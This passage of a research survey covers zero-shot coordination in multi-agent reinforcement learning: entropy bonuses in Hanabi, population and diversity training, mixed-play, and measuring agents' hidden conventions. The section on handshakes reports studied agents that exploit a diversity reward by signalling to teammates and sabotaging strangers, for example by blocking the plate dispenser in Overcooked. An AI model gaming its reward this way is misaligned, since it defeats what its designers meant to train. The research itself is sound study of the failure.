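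The two-player score of 24.45 is also higher than the 24.30 of the best off-belief agents. Forkel and colleagues picked 0.05 because it did best in an earlier sweep, then trained new agents at that value so that a lucky batch would not inflate the result. A two-player run took a little over 40 hours, while their six-level version of off-belief learning took more than 240.

### How randomness stops a code from forming

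Forkel and colleagues' three-action game is small enough to show the effect by hand. The players earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third.

Suppose that early in training both players choose the first action 30% of the time, the second 24% and the third 46%. To either player, the first action is then worth 2 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 + 0.46 = 0.58. The second is worth 0.34 and the third 1. With the entropy bonus, the best reply is not to take the third action every time but to spread the choices according to

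p(a) ∝ exp(value(a) / α).

If α is 0.8, each player's lean towards the first action over the second grows from 6 percentage points to 7.6. Each player then faces a partner with a stronger lean and leans further, so an accidental preference becomes a convention. If α is 1.2, the lean shrinks to 5.6 points and keeps shrinking until the players treat the first two actions alike. The threshold is about 1.1 by this calculation, and in Forkel and colleagues' experiments the agents stopped breaking the symmetry somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

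Agents trained at α = 1.2 are compatible, but they act too randomly. They choose the third action only 44% of the time and average about 0.69 points. The fix is to have each agent always take its most probable action after training, which Forkel and colleagues call greedification. Here the most probable action is the third, which earns 1 with any partner. The scores in the Hanabi table also come from greedified agents.

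Forkel and colleagues prove a similar result for every game of this kind. Each game has a finite threshold for α, above which training has a single resting point and reaches it from any starting point. When α is very large, the reward hardly matters and the only resting point is to choose at random. As α decreases, this point moves gradually, and at first no second one appears. Relabelling a resting point according to a symmetry of the game also gives a resting point, so when there is only one, it must respect every symmetry.

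At the resting point, an agent's probabilities follow the formula above, with each action's value calculated for the agent's real partner. Off-belief learning uses the same formula, with its temperature in place of α, but calculates the values as if a fixed policy had made all the past moves. The methods differ less when α is very high, because the real partner then also moves almost at random and its hints carry little beyond their literal content.

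The proof applies to policies that store a separate set of numbers for every possible history and are trained in infinitely small steps along the exact average direction of improvement. Real training uses neural networks and noisy steps of finite size. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now offer it only as a conjecture. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Hanabi agents, though they are evidence that the effect also occurs in real training.

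The form of the bonus matters too. PPO rewards randomness in the current choice. Some other methods also reward an agent for reaching situations where it can be random later, which can give it more reason to break the symmetry. Suppose that whenever the players in the three-action game earn 2, they get an extra round with ten pointless actions to choose from. An agent rewarded for future randomness has an incentive to reach that round, which requires both players to agree on the first action or on the second. Raising α strengthens that incentive.

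### Where it fails

Even if self-play always leads to the same policy, that policy needn't be a good one. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, Alice gives up 3 points to remove the barrier, and either player can end the game and receive 1 point. At values of α just above 8, the trained agents stop using the lamp. Alice removes the barrier, Bob names the pet, and they earn 7 points with any partner.

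When Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for removing the barrier to 8 points, this no longer worked at any value of α they tried. Removing the barrier is still the best policy that favours neither lamp code, since it earns 10 − 8 = 2 points and stopping earns 1. But with α at 8, a Bob who can see a cat names it only about 71% of the time. His answer is then worth 6.8 points on average, so Alice expects to lose 1.2 points by showing him the pet, and she learns to stop instead. At lower values of α, Bob would be reliable enough, but by then the players have a private lamp code. The best policy needs a partner who acts almost without error, and the bonus prevents that.

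The method can also miss an option that stands out. Suppose two players earn 3 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. The third action is the safe choice for strangers. But against a nearly random partner, the first two have a higher expected payoff, so the agents choose between them with equal probability and earn an average of 1.5. Off-belief learning fails in the same way in the ten-lever game.

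Exact ties of this sort rarely survive in a neural network. One of the two actions ends up slightly more probable, and an agent that takes the most probable action will then choose it every time. The favored action may differ from run to run. This probably happened when Benintendi and colleagues tried high entropy in their game of picking the same card out of five. They raised the entropy coefficient as high as 100,000, but cross-play scores never rose above chance, and with greedy choices the gap between self-play and cross-play never closed.

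Results were mixed elsewhere. In a game where two agents have to collect apples together, high entropy raised both self-play and cross-play scores and left a small gap between them. In one of the newer Overcooked kitchens, where only one cook knows the recipe, agents trained with the best setting for cross-play scored 125 in cross-play, compared with 104 for ordinary training. Agents trained with the best setting for self-play scored 209 with their own partners and 121 with others.

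The method works better in Overcooked's original kitchens. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play there could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.5, five times the highest value in the earlier studies they knew of. In Yokai, by contrast, the gap closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn the game.

Besides the entropy coefficient, a setting called λ also matters. PPO evaluates an action partly by the rewards that followed and partly by a second network's prediction of them. λ sets the mix, with low values relying more on the prediction. If the second network happens to overrate red hints, for example, the agent will learn to favour red. The two-player Hanabi scores below all use α = 0.05.

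| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

So 0.05 is not a special value. At λ = 0.8 the agents look slightly better in self-play than at 0.9, but they lose a third of their points with partners they didn't train with. The last row shows that agents with a gap of zero can still play poorly.

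These figures come from only four runs per setting. With α at 0.01 and λ at 0.9, one set of two-player runs averaged 15.45 in cross-play, and another, apparently with the same settings, averaged 22.78. The self-play scores also differ (24.51 and 24.18), so something else may have changed between the two sets. Either way, the gain from higher entropy in two-player Hanabi could be much smaller than nine points. With three or more players, the low-entropy scores are so poor that this sort of variation hardly matters.

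### The Rainbow agents

An unplanned exception had appeared in Hanabi years earlier. Besides the ACHA agents that failed so badly with each other, Bard and colleagues trained agents with Rainbow, a method that learns a value for each action. The Rainbow runs all ended in nearly the same strategy. These agents gave colour hints only a third or a quarter as often as the ACHA agents did, and attached no particular meaning to any colour. They mostly hinted ranks, and a rank hint usually meant "your newest card is playable".

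Tables of the agents' play show that the runs were similar. In two runs, a player who had just learned which of its cards were 1s, 2s or 3s then played its newest card between 47% and 54% of the time.

Bard and colleagues treated the similarity between Rainbow runs as established and entered only the best Rainbow agent in their cross-play tests, so they didn't measure how well different runs would score together. That agent averaged 20.64 when paired with a copy of itself. It scored no better with ACHA agents than they did with each other.

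They suggest two reasons for the agreement. Rainbow agents remembered only the last action, which rules out many elaborate codes. They also began by acting mostly at random, and since random players lose all their lives in almost every game, the agents would have learned that every action is worth about zero. All the runs would then have started from effectively the same place, whatever their initial weights.

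Forkel and colleagues' results count against the first reason. Their PPO agents that could see only the latest observation needed *more* entropy to become compatible than agents with a memory did. They explain that an agent without a memory has to convey everything in one move, which requires a very specialised code. Rainbow and PPO learn in different ways, so this doesn't refute the suggestion, but a short memory clearly isn't enough to make runs compatible. The second reason seems more promising. Like high entropy, the mechanism it describes keeps small early accidents from taking hold until the agent has learned something about the game.

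### Games that need no shared code

A small example shows why optimal strategies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the number where they meet is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The row player can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by choosing either A or B. The column player can hold the row player to at most 0 by choosing either X or Y. One training run might end with A against X and another with B against Y. If the A player then meets the Y player, the row player gets exactly 0, because A guarantees at least 0 and Y guarantees at most 0.

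The same argument works for any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, including games where optimal play is random. Each such game has a value, v. An optimal strategy for one side gets at least v against every opponent, and an optimal strategy for the other side holds the first to at most v. So any two optimal strategies, one for each side, produce v when they play each other, even if they came from different training runs.

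Two optimal poker players may bet in different patterns, and their bets carry information about their hands. But neither needs to interpret the other's bets correctly, because each strategy guarantees a minimum expected result however the opponent bets. A Hanabi player has no such guarantee, because no way of hinting works well under every interpretation a partner might make.

The protection applies to optimal strategies, so a self-play program whose strategy is not close to optimal can still lose badly to an unfamiliar opponent. It also disappears when there is a third player. MacQueen and Wright (2023) show this in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* with a game of attack and defence. Player 0 can defend or relax. Players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other, and a successful attack takes one point from the victim.

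Self-play can settle on a state in which player 0 relaxes while the other two attack each other to no effect. No player can gain by changing alone. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, it would win a point from player 0 and lose one to player 2. But relaxing, which was a good choice in training, loses player 0 two points if it later meets two opponents who both attack it.

Training together can also make the players' choices depend on one another. Self-play methods that minimise regret (how much better a player would have done with some other fixed choice) may settle on a pattern in which the players use their shared history to coordinate, as drivers at a junction use a traffic light. An agent that joins a new team doesn't share that history with its new partners.

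Yet self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright look for a property to explain this. A game is *polymatrix* if it splits into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, where each player uses the same strategy in all of their games and adds up the results. If every pair's payoffs sum to a constant, as in a game of pure conflict, regret-minimising self-play leads to strategies that no longer depend on a shared history. The game of attack and defence also has this property, so the property isn't sufficient by itself. The strategies must also be nearly optimal within each pair. Player 0's decision to relax doesn't meet this condition, because either opponent could gain by attacking in its separate game with player 0.

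Few games split up perfectly, so the result allows for error. With n players, an agent that moves from its training partners to the worst possible new ones loses at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

Here δ is the largest error in any player's payoff when a sum of two-player constant-sum games approximates the real game, and γ is the most a player could gain by changing strategy in one of those two-player games. A second version of the bound covers only opponents that also come from self-play, and it requires the approximation to hold only for strategies that self-play learns.

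MacQueen and Wright tested this version on three-player Leduc poker, a miniature game with eight cards. Across 900 training runs, in 30 groups of 30, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which limits the loss to about 0.026. On average, the bound was about two and a half times the largest losses they measured. They conjecture that full-sized multiplayer poker works the same way, at least among good players.

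A game called Tiny Hanabi provides a contrast. Chance deals hand A or hand B, and only the first player sees it. That player gives one of two signals, and the other two each choose an action. Everybody scores 1 if both actions fit the hand, and 0 otherwise. Across 30 runs from different starting points, some runs learned one code and some the other, and players with different codes scored 0 when they played together. The measured δ was 0.5 and γ was about 0, so the bound permits a loss of 1, which matches the observed loss. The best approximation the program could find was a game in which every outcome pays 0.5, which preserves nothing of the original game.

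The bound would be about this large for any fully cooperative game, including ones without a coordination problem, such as the Overcooked kitchens where separately trained agents had hardly any cross-play gap. If n players share a reward that can be 0 or 1, their payoffs sum to 0 in some outcomes and to n in others. A constant total can be within nδ of both only if δ is at least 0.5, and the bound then allows the team to lose everything. Restricting the calculation to learned strategies helps only if those strategies already score about the same in every pairing, and running cross-play would show that directly. MacQueen and Wright's result explains well why poker is safe, but it doesn't separate safe cooperative games from unsafe ones.

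### Compatible agents can share a convention

Strangers do well in games of pure conflict without shared conventions, but those who do well in Hanabi may simply have the same conventions. Forkel and colleagues' agents score 24.45 with unfamiliar partners, almost three points more than the best literal players. Part of that advantage could come from inferences that any sensible partner would draw. The Rainbow agents' rule, though, is clearly a convention, since "your oldest card is playable" could have worked just as well. The higher levels of off-belief learning also rely heavily on conventions that separate runs share.

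The high-entropy theorem allows this. The single policy it guarantees must treat the five colours alike, but no symmetry of Hanabi maps the newest card to the oldest. The policy can therefore favour either card, and every run will favour the same one.

Suppose that every run of the cat-and-dog game starts with an Alice who lights the lamp for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs. Nearly all the runs will then end with "on" for cat, and agents from separate runs will earn 10 together. The code is as arbitrary as before. Bob still learns that answering "cat" to a lit lamp is worth +10, as he does in runs whose agents fail with half of all strangers. He depends on Alice's policy as much as those agents do, but cross-play can't reveal this dependence because every Alice he meets has that policy.

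## Do varied training partners help, and can agents learn to recognise their own team?

If Bob has only met Alices who use one lamp code, he has no reason to learn any other. The remedies described so far change what agents see, what they infer or how randomly they act, but each agent still trains mostly with copies of itself. Another approach is to train an agent with many partners who play in different ways.

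### Training with a population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple way to train with varied partners, called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the agent at half its final score, and the finished agent. They then froze these partners and trained one new agent to score as well as possible with them. The finished agents may follow different conventions, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players.

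The earlier versions mattered a great deal. The table shows average deliveries per game with new partners.

| New partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents from other runs | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained network | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with finished partners meets the conventions of 32 separate runs, but when paired with an imitation of a human player, it delivers less than half as much as an agent that also trained with unfinished partners. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice with slow and clumsy partners, which fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar situations cause many failures in Overcooked. In a trial with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agents also scored highest, and people preferred them to the self-play agents and to agents trained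 with a model of human play.

Different seeds don't guarantee different conventions, however. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reward the population for variety. Their method, TrajeDi, trains n partners π₁ to πₙ together with an agent, BR, that has to work with all of them. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) writes it, training maximises

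J(BR) + α JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σ [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ)],

where J with a single policy is its self-play score. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the partners' play differs. It is zero if they all play identically and highest if anyone could tell from a single game which partner was playing.

Lupu and colleagues tested this with other-play agents in Hanabi. Individual agents scored 23.65 in cross-play, and agents trained with an ordinary pool of them scored 23.66. Adding the reward for variety raised this to 24.09. The pool alone made almost no difference, perhaps because its members already played alike. The test used a version of Hanabi with modified rules, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the standard game.

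Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, get a varied population out of a single network. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random number and shows it to only one player, the specialiser. The other player, the accommodator, has to guess the number from how the specialiser plays. Both receive

game reward + λ log q(z | o),

where q(z | o) is the probability that the accommodator gives to the correct number z after observing o, and λ sets the weight of the guessing task. The specialiser learns a recognisable style for each number, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. Only the accommodator plays in the tests. Adding Any-Play to SAD raised its cross-play score in Hanabi from 4.5 to 13.5 and lowered its self-play score from 23.9 to 21.6.

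Any-Play's results can depend on how many numbers there are. In the cat-and-dog game, all the agents were compatible when there were four numbers, one for each action open to Alice. Her action then revealed the number and nothing about the pet, so Bob learned to rely only on seeing the pet himself. With two, three, five or six numbers, some pairs still had conflicting codes.

Variety can also come from the game itself. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents by ordinary self-play in a constantly changing set of kitchens, and kept the five standard kitchens for testing. In those five, the agents did better in cross-play than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained there. In 100 new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero.

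A likely reason is that a habit tied to one counter is useless when the counters keep moving, while a habit such as stepping out of a partner's way works everywhere. In trials with 80 people, the agents bumped into their partners less than any of the others and received the best ratings. The highest scores, however, went to agents that had trained in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes moved at random.

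### Partners from other methods

Lucas and Allen propose measuring *inter-algorithm cross-play*, the average score with partners from other training methods. This test can expose conventions shared by all runs of a method. They paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods and ran 2,500 games for each pair. The last column below includes only partners from three methods that were not designed for play with strangers.

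| Method | Self-play | Other runs of the same method | Other methods | Partners not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same with other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Other-play raised scores by more than four points when agents from different runs of the same method played together, but it didn't help when they played with agents trained by other methods. It stops an agent from using private colour codes, but doesn't teach it to understand a partner that still uses them. Off-belief learning has the best score between its own runs and the worst with agents trained by other methods. All its runs approach the same policy, which at level 5 relies heavily on conventions that the other agents never learned.

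These scores depend on which agents are in the pool, as Lucas and Allen acknowledge. Of the 104 agents they borrowed from earlier work, 74 were built on SAD, so the pool favours agents that work well with SAD's conventions. Off-belief agents did well with the human stand-ins, so their score of 5.2 here doesn't mean they cooperate badly with every partner.

Even a small change in training can stop self-play agents from working together. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, trained self-play agents for Overcooked with an entropy coefficient of either 0.01 or 0.05. In one kitchen, agents with the same coefficient tended to work well together, but agents with different coefficients were completely incompatible.

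More recent Hanabi results show the same pattern. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) built a population of training partners from one shared network, with a separate output section for each partner. An agent trained with five such partners averaged 20.77 points when paired with agents from other runs of the same method, and 15.95 when paired with 40 self-play agents from other methods. On the same two tests, off-belief learning scored 23.80 and 3.80, and other-play scored 14.94 and 13.48. An older population method scored within a point of the new one on both tests.

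Adding training partners helped only up to a point. In five-player Hanabi, the new method's score with outsiders rose from 6.18 with two training partners to 11.35 with five and 11.39 with eight, then fell to 9.10 with fifteen. Variety also mattered. When Hui and colleagues removed the reward for playing differently, the training partners soon chose the same actions, and cross-play scores fell.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. Its agent, R3D2, trains by plain self-play but uses a small language model to read text descriptions of the game and of each possible action. The red and blue versions of a situation then differ by only a few words, which may make it easier for the agent to treat the colours alike. Three separately trained two-player agents averaged 23.7 points both with themselves and with each other.

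Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that R3D2 also plays better with agents trained by other methods. Their pairwise scores support this for off-belief partners, with whom R3D2 averages 10.8 and plain self-play agents average 3.6. But R3D2 averages only 6.5 with plain self-play agents and 6.8 with other-play agents, while those two kinds of agent average 15.4 when paired with each other. Averaged over partners from the three methods other than its own, R3D2 scores 8.1 and plain self-play scores 8.5. The text seems to have led separate R3D2 runs to the same conventions without making the agents much better at understanding the conventions of other methods.

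### How a reward for variety produces handshakes

Rewarding partners for acting differently has a weakness, because different actions don't always mean different conventions. Two cooks may take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh instead measure difference by failure. They train agents one after another and reward each new one for

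self-play score − α × cross-play score,

where the cross-play partner is the earlier agent with which it works best. A new agent that merely takes another route gains nothing, because it still works well with the old one.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose that two teams cook in the same way, so that any mixture of their players earns 200 points. With α at 1, the second team's training score is 200 − 200 = 0. The team could raise it by finding a different way to cook, but it could also learn to cooperate only with its own members. Sarkar and colleagues give an example in Overcooked:

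1. The blue cook puts a plate in an odd place.
2. A green cook from the same team picks it up. A green cook from another team keeps fetching onions.
3. If the plate has moved, Blue cooks normally. If it is still there, Blue ruins the rest of the game, for example by doing nothing.

If the plate routine wastes 5 points' worth of time, the team earns 195 with its own members. If Blue's sabotage cuts the score with outsiders to 0, the training score rises from 0 to 195, although the team's way of cooking hasn't changed. Sarkar and colleagues call an early exchange like the plate routine a *handshake*.

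Handshakes make a population look more varied than it is. They also make its members poor practice partners for working with people, who don't usually sabotage a task because their partner missed a signal.

### Mixed-play

The sabotage works because Blue can tell when the reward has been reversed. If the plate is still in its place, Blue is in cross-play, where training rewards a low score. Sarkar and colleagues' remedy, *mixed-play*, makes this sign unreliable. Each mixed-play game has a switch at a random moment. Before the switch, the program chooses the players' actions at random from those of the new team and those of the cross-play pairing. After it, both players belong to the new team and training rewards them for a high score, but they aren't told that the switch has happened.

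Blue may now see the untouched plate while playing with a teammate. Suppose the team could still earn 100 points from there. Sabotage adds 100α to the training score in cross-play and subtracts 100β in mixed-play, where β is the weight of mixed-play. If both kinds of game reach this position equally often, sabotage lowers the average training score once β exceeds α.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game in which two players stand on a line of five spaces. The players score when they land on the same space, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. No sensible player would step off, so doing so is a clear sign of sabotage.

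| β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first agent | Cross-play games in which a player steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

At β = 0.5, the new agent plays perfectly with itself and no longer steps off the line. It still scores little with the first agent because their conventions really do differ. At β = 1, the new agent exactly copies the first agent's play in 24% of games, so the pressure to differ has become too weak.

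The method also produced better practice partners for training an agent to play with people. In a test with 25 people on Coordination Ring, a person and an agent trained with the mixed-play population delivered 3.68 dishes on average. The average was 2.48 when the agent's practice partners had trained without mixed-play, and 2.08 with a plain self-play agent.

But mixed-play doesn't always work. When Lauffer and colleagues ran it in Overcooked's Cramped Room, the agents scored 220 with themselves and 2 with each other. In cross-play, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish.

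Lauffer and colleagues attribute the failure to a kind of sabotage that doesn't require a handshake. In the game below, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two natural teams are A with C and B with E. Each team earns 1, and mixed teams earn 0. If the first team's column player switches from C to D, the team's own score falls by only 0.1, but its column player's score with the other team's row player falls by a full point. A reward for low cross-play therefore favours the switch, even though D is worse than C against either row. The players see nothing before they choose, so hiding whether the partner is a teammate can't prevent the switch.

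Lauffer and colleagues' own method, rational policy gradient, removes the reward for failure. Each agent trains only to score well with a partner called its manipulator. The manipulators adjust their play so that the agents they train will score badly with one another, and the manipulators are discarded after training. An agent can still become incompatible with others, but only by learning a sensible response to some possible partner. In Cramped Room, these agents scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, which suggests that the earlier failures there were all sabotage. The method takes about three times as long as the version without manipulators, and the researchers have no proof that it always produces sensible agents.

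### Failing with a stranger and recognising one

Lauffer and colleagues also used a manipulator to look for weaknesses in an ordinary self-play agent in Cramped Room. The agent scored 240 with itself but only 4.6 with the partner they found. It relied on both cooks moving round each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to move. Cross-play between seeds had shown almost no gap in this kitchen, probably because agents from different seeds had all learned to move clockwise.

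This agent doesn't recognise that its partner is a stranger, and it fails because it keeps following the rule that works with its own copies. Blue, by contrast, could have cooked with the stranger, but it treats the unclaimed plate as a cue to stop cooperating.

To do this, Blue needs a move that teammates and strangers answer differently. Suppose that half of its partners are teammates, who always pick up the plate, and that 5% of strangers happen to pick it up too. If the plate moves, the probability that the partner is a teammate is

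0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95,

and if it stays, the partner must be a stranger. Blue's network need not calculate these numbers. It only has to respond differently to the two outcomes.

The outcome also has to remain available when Blue acts on it. An agent with memory can store it, but here memory isn't needed because the plate is still on the counter. Even a network that sees only the present moment could use this handshake.

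Finally, Blue needs a second way of behaving and a reason to learn it. Ordinary self-play provides no reason, because every partner is a teammate that always answers correctly, so what the agent would do after a wrong answer never affects its score. If training also rewards low cross-play scores, the response to a wrong answer starts to matter. Sarkar and colleagues point out that the agent can then learn to sabotage its partner after a wrong answer, with almost no loss in self-play score.

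The second behaviour can also help. In a game where two players score by bringing coins of the same colour, some of Lauffer and colleagues' agents first collected different colours in cross-play. When the mismatch became apparent, they collected a matching coin and earned part of the reward. These agents also act differently when a partner doesn't follow their code, but this doesn't settle whether they represent themselves in any way.

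To distinguish a handshake from an ordinary clash of conventions, researchers could take a stranger that fails with Blue and change only its response to the plate. If Blue then cooks normally and the score recovers, the handshake was the cause. Correcting one response would do little for two ordinary Hanabi agents with conflicting codes, because they would still misread the next hint.

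## Can conventions be located and measured in an agent's play?

A researcher would have to know which of a Hanabi agent's moves carry a private meaning before translating its hints into another agent's conventions. A low cross-play score doesn't help much with this, because it shows that something clashed but not what or where.

Counting what an agent does after each of its partner's moves can reveal a convention in clear cases. One of Bard and colleagues' ACHA agents discarded its fourth card after 37% to 45% of colour hints, whichever colour the partner named, although this discard made up only 10% of its moves overall. Nothing in the rules connects colours with fourth cards, so this is clearly a convention. Other habits, such as playing a card after learning that it is a 1, are harder to interpret because the agent may simply be taking the hint literally. Distinguishing a convention from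 a literal reading requires a baseline for how well the agent would have done using literal information alone.

### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues provide such a standard for every card played. Their program replays a game and stops before each play. From the hints the player has received and the cards it can see, the program calculates the exact probability that the card will fail. Then

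convention gap = average literal probability of failure − share of plays that actually fail,

in percentage points.

In an invented example, the red stack stands at 1, and a player knows from a hint that one of its cards is red. The player can see a red 3 in its partner's hand and a red 4 in the discard pile. That leaves seven possible red cards: two 1s, two 2s, a 3, a 4 and the 5. Only the 2s can be played, so the literal probability of failure is 5/7, or about 71.4%. If an agent makes 100 plays like this and five fail, the gap for those plays is 66.4 points. If it also plays 100 cards that it knows are safe, the gap over all 200 plays is 33.2 points, because the safe plays add no expected or actual failures but double the number of plays.

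Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what it has seen in the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the facts those choices reveal. If the first two conditions hold but the gap does not tend to zero, the partner's choices carry extra information. The researchers also simulated partners that met all three conditions, and the gap was −0.01 points over 2.06 million plays.

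The gap measures reasonable inferences and arbitrary conventions together. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards produces a positive gap, though any sensible player might give such hints without prior agreement. With such a partner, a rule-based program that played the card it was told about had a gap of 15.5 points.

A gap of zero is just as ambiguous, because a program that plays only safe cards will always have a zero gap, whatever its partner's hints imply. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out. The measure leaves out discards too, so it would miss the ACHA agent's fourth-card convention.

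### Where agents and people rely on conventions

Off-belief agents suit this measure because agents at each level infer more from past moves than those at the level below. Fukushima and colleagues compared them with people in 425 two-player games from hanab.live.

| Players | Literal probability of failure | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
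| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The higher levels play cards that look riskier from literal information alone, yet they fail less often than level 1. Fukushima and Puphal traced about three quarters of level 5's total gap to a single situation, in which a player plays a card immediately after its partner has named the card's colour. The colour reveals nothing about the rank, so these plays have a literal failure probability of 41.1%, but only 0.8% of them fail. This pattern suggests a simple rule that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

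Level 5 relies on such inferences mostly in the middle of the game. Its gap is under 7 points in the first five turns, reaches almost 37 points shortly after turn 20, and is small again near the end.

The human gap is larger than level 5's, even though the human games scored lower, averaging 18.52 points compared with 24.16. These people play on a site whose community publishes and teaches its conventions, and they seem to bring those conventions to their games. The gap was still 22.1 points among pairs who met only once in the collection and whose members each appeared in at most two games. Casual players might have a much smaller gap.

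Breaking the gap down by situation also reveals a human convention that the agents lack. In 193 plays, a person responded to a colour hint about one card by playing a different card that no hint had pointed to. Based on the literal information in the hints, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. This pattern fits the convention known as the finesse. Level 5 hardly ever makes such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief training may be unable to produce them, because each level interprets a hint as the level below would have used it, and the sequence starts from random hints.

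They also tested whether imitation preserves the finesse. A network trained on 1,700 human games learned the common response to colour hints, with a gap of 59.9 points when it played its newest card. For plays that followed a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. The researchers attribute this difference to the small number of examples. But the network was too weak to play with copies of itself, so they tested it with a level-5 partner. That partner doesn't use hints in this way, so even a perfect imitator of human play might have misread it.

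### What happens when a convention is blocked

Fukushima and Puphal blocked particular plays to test how much a level-5 agent depended on them, since a large gap in some situation doesn't show this. When the agent was about to play a card in the chosen situation, their program removed that option and the agent took its next-best action. The network stayed the same, and the blocked and unblocked games used the same decks.

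The researchers first stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. Plays of cards last hinted at earlier rose from 34% to 66% of the total, and the gap for these plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points. When they instead banned all plays of cards that had received only colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points and the overall gap shrank to 3.5.

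Blocking any frequent move disrupts an agent, whatever the move means. As a control, the researchers therefore blocked plays at random, at the same rate but regardless of the situation. The situation that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, while blocking equally many random plays lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 is too small to distinguish from zero.

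When Fukushima and Puphal blocked the eight largest contributors together, the score fell by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking each one separately add up to 0.77. Their explanation is that an agent can usually act on the same information in another situation, unless that situation is blocked too. Some alternatives remained even with all eight blocked. Colour-hinted cards that the player held for one extra turn rose from 1.5% to 16.3% of plays, and their gap was still 52.9 points.

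This evidence for rerouting is fairly direct, but the extra loss is less certain. None of the random controls blocked as many plays as the joint block did, and frequent disruption may do disproportionate damage. Extrapolating from the lighter controls suggests that ordinary disruption doesn't explain about 0.8 of the 1.84 points. The agents also had no chance to retrain, and retraining might have reduced the loss.

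These experiments bear on Bard and colleagues' caution that speaking of a learned policy's conventions is "merely a convenient abstraction to aid discussion". Programmers write a rule-based agent's conventions as rules and can delete them, but nobody has found a corresponding part to delete in a trained network.

The abstraction describes something real about how agents play. Fukushima and Puphal used half of level 5's games to sort plays into about a hundred situations. In the other half, these situations explained 57% of the variation in how far individual plays' results departed from the literal odds. Blocking the plays also changed the scores.

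The blocking experiments can't show whether a network encodes its conventions separately. Rerouting doesn't prove that the network lacks a single rule for colour hints, because a program with an explicit rule, "a colour-hinted card is playable", would also play the card a turn later if someone blocked its first attempt. Bard and colleagues' caution on this point therefore still applies.

### Relying on conventions without failing with strangers

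Level 5 agents rely heavily on conventions, yet agents from separate training runs cooperate well. Fukushima and Puphal tested every pairing of different levels from 2 to 5, using all 25 combinations of the five training runs at each level. Average scores ranged from 22.84 to 23.80, and the agents' gaps ranged from about 13 to 19 points. The agents could interpret one another's choices because training had led them to similar conventions.

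Level 1 relies on conventions least, but it is a poor partner for level 5. Together they averaged 18.62 points over the 25 combinations, less than level 1 scores with itself. A level-1 partner may name a colour just to state a fact. In one set of these games, 13.3% of level 5's plays immediately after a colour hint failed, compared with 0.8% in self-play, although its policy was the same in both cases.

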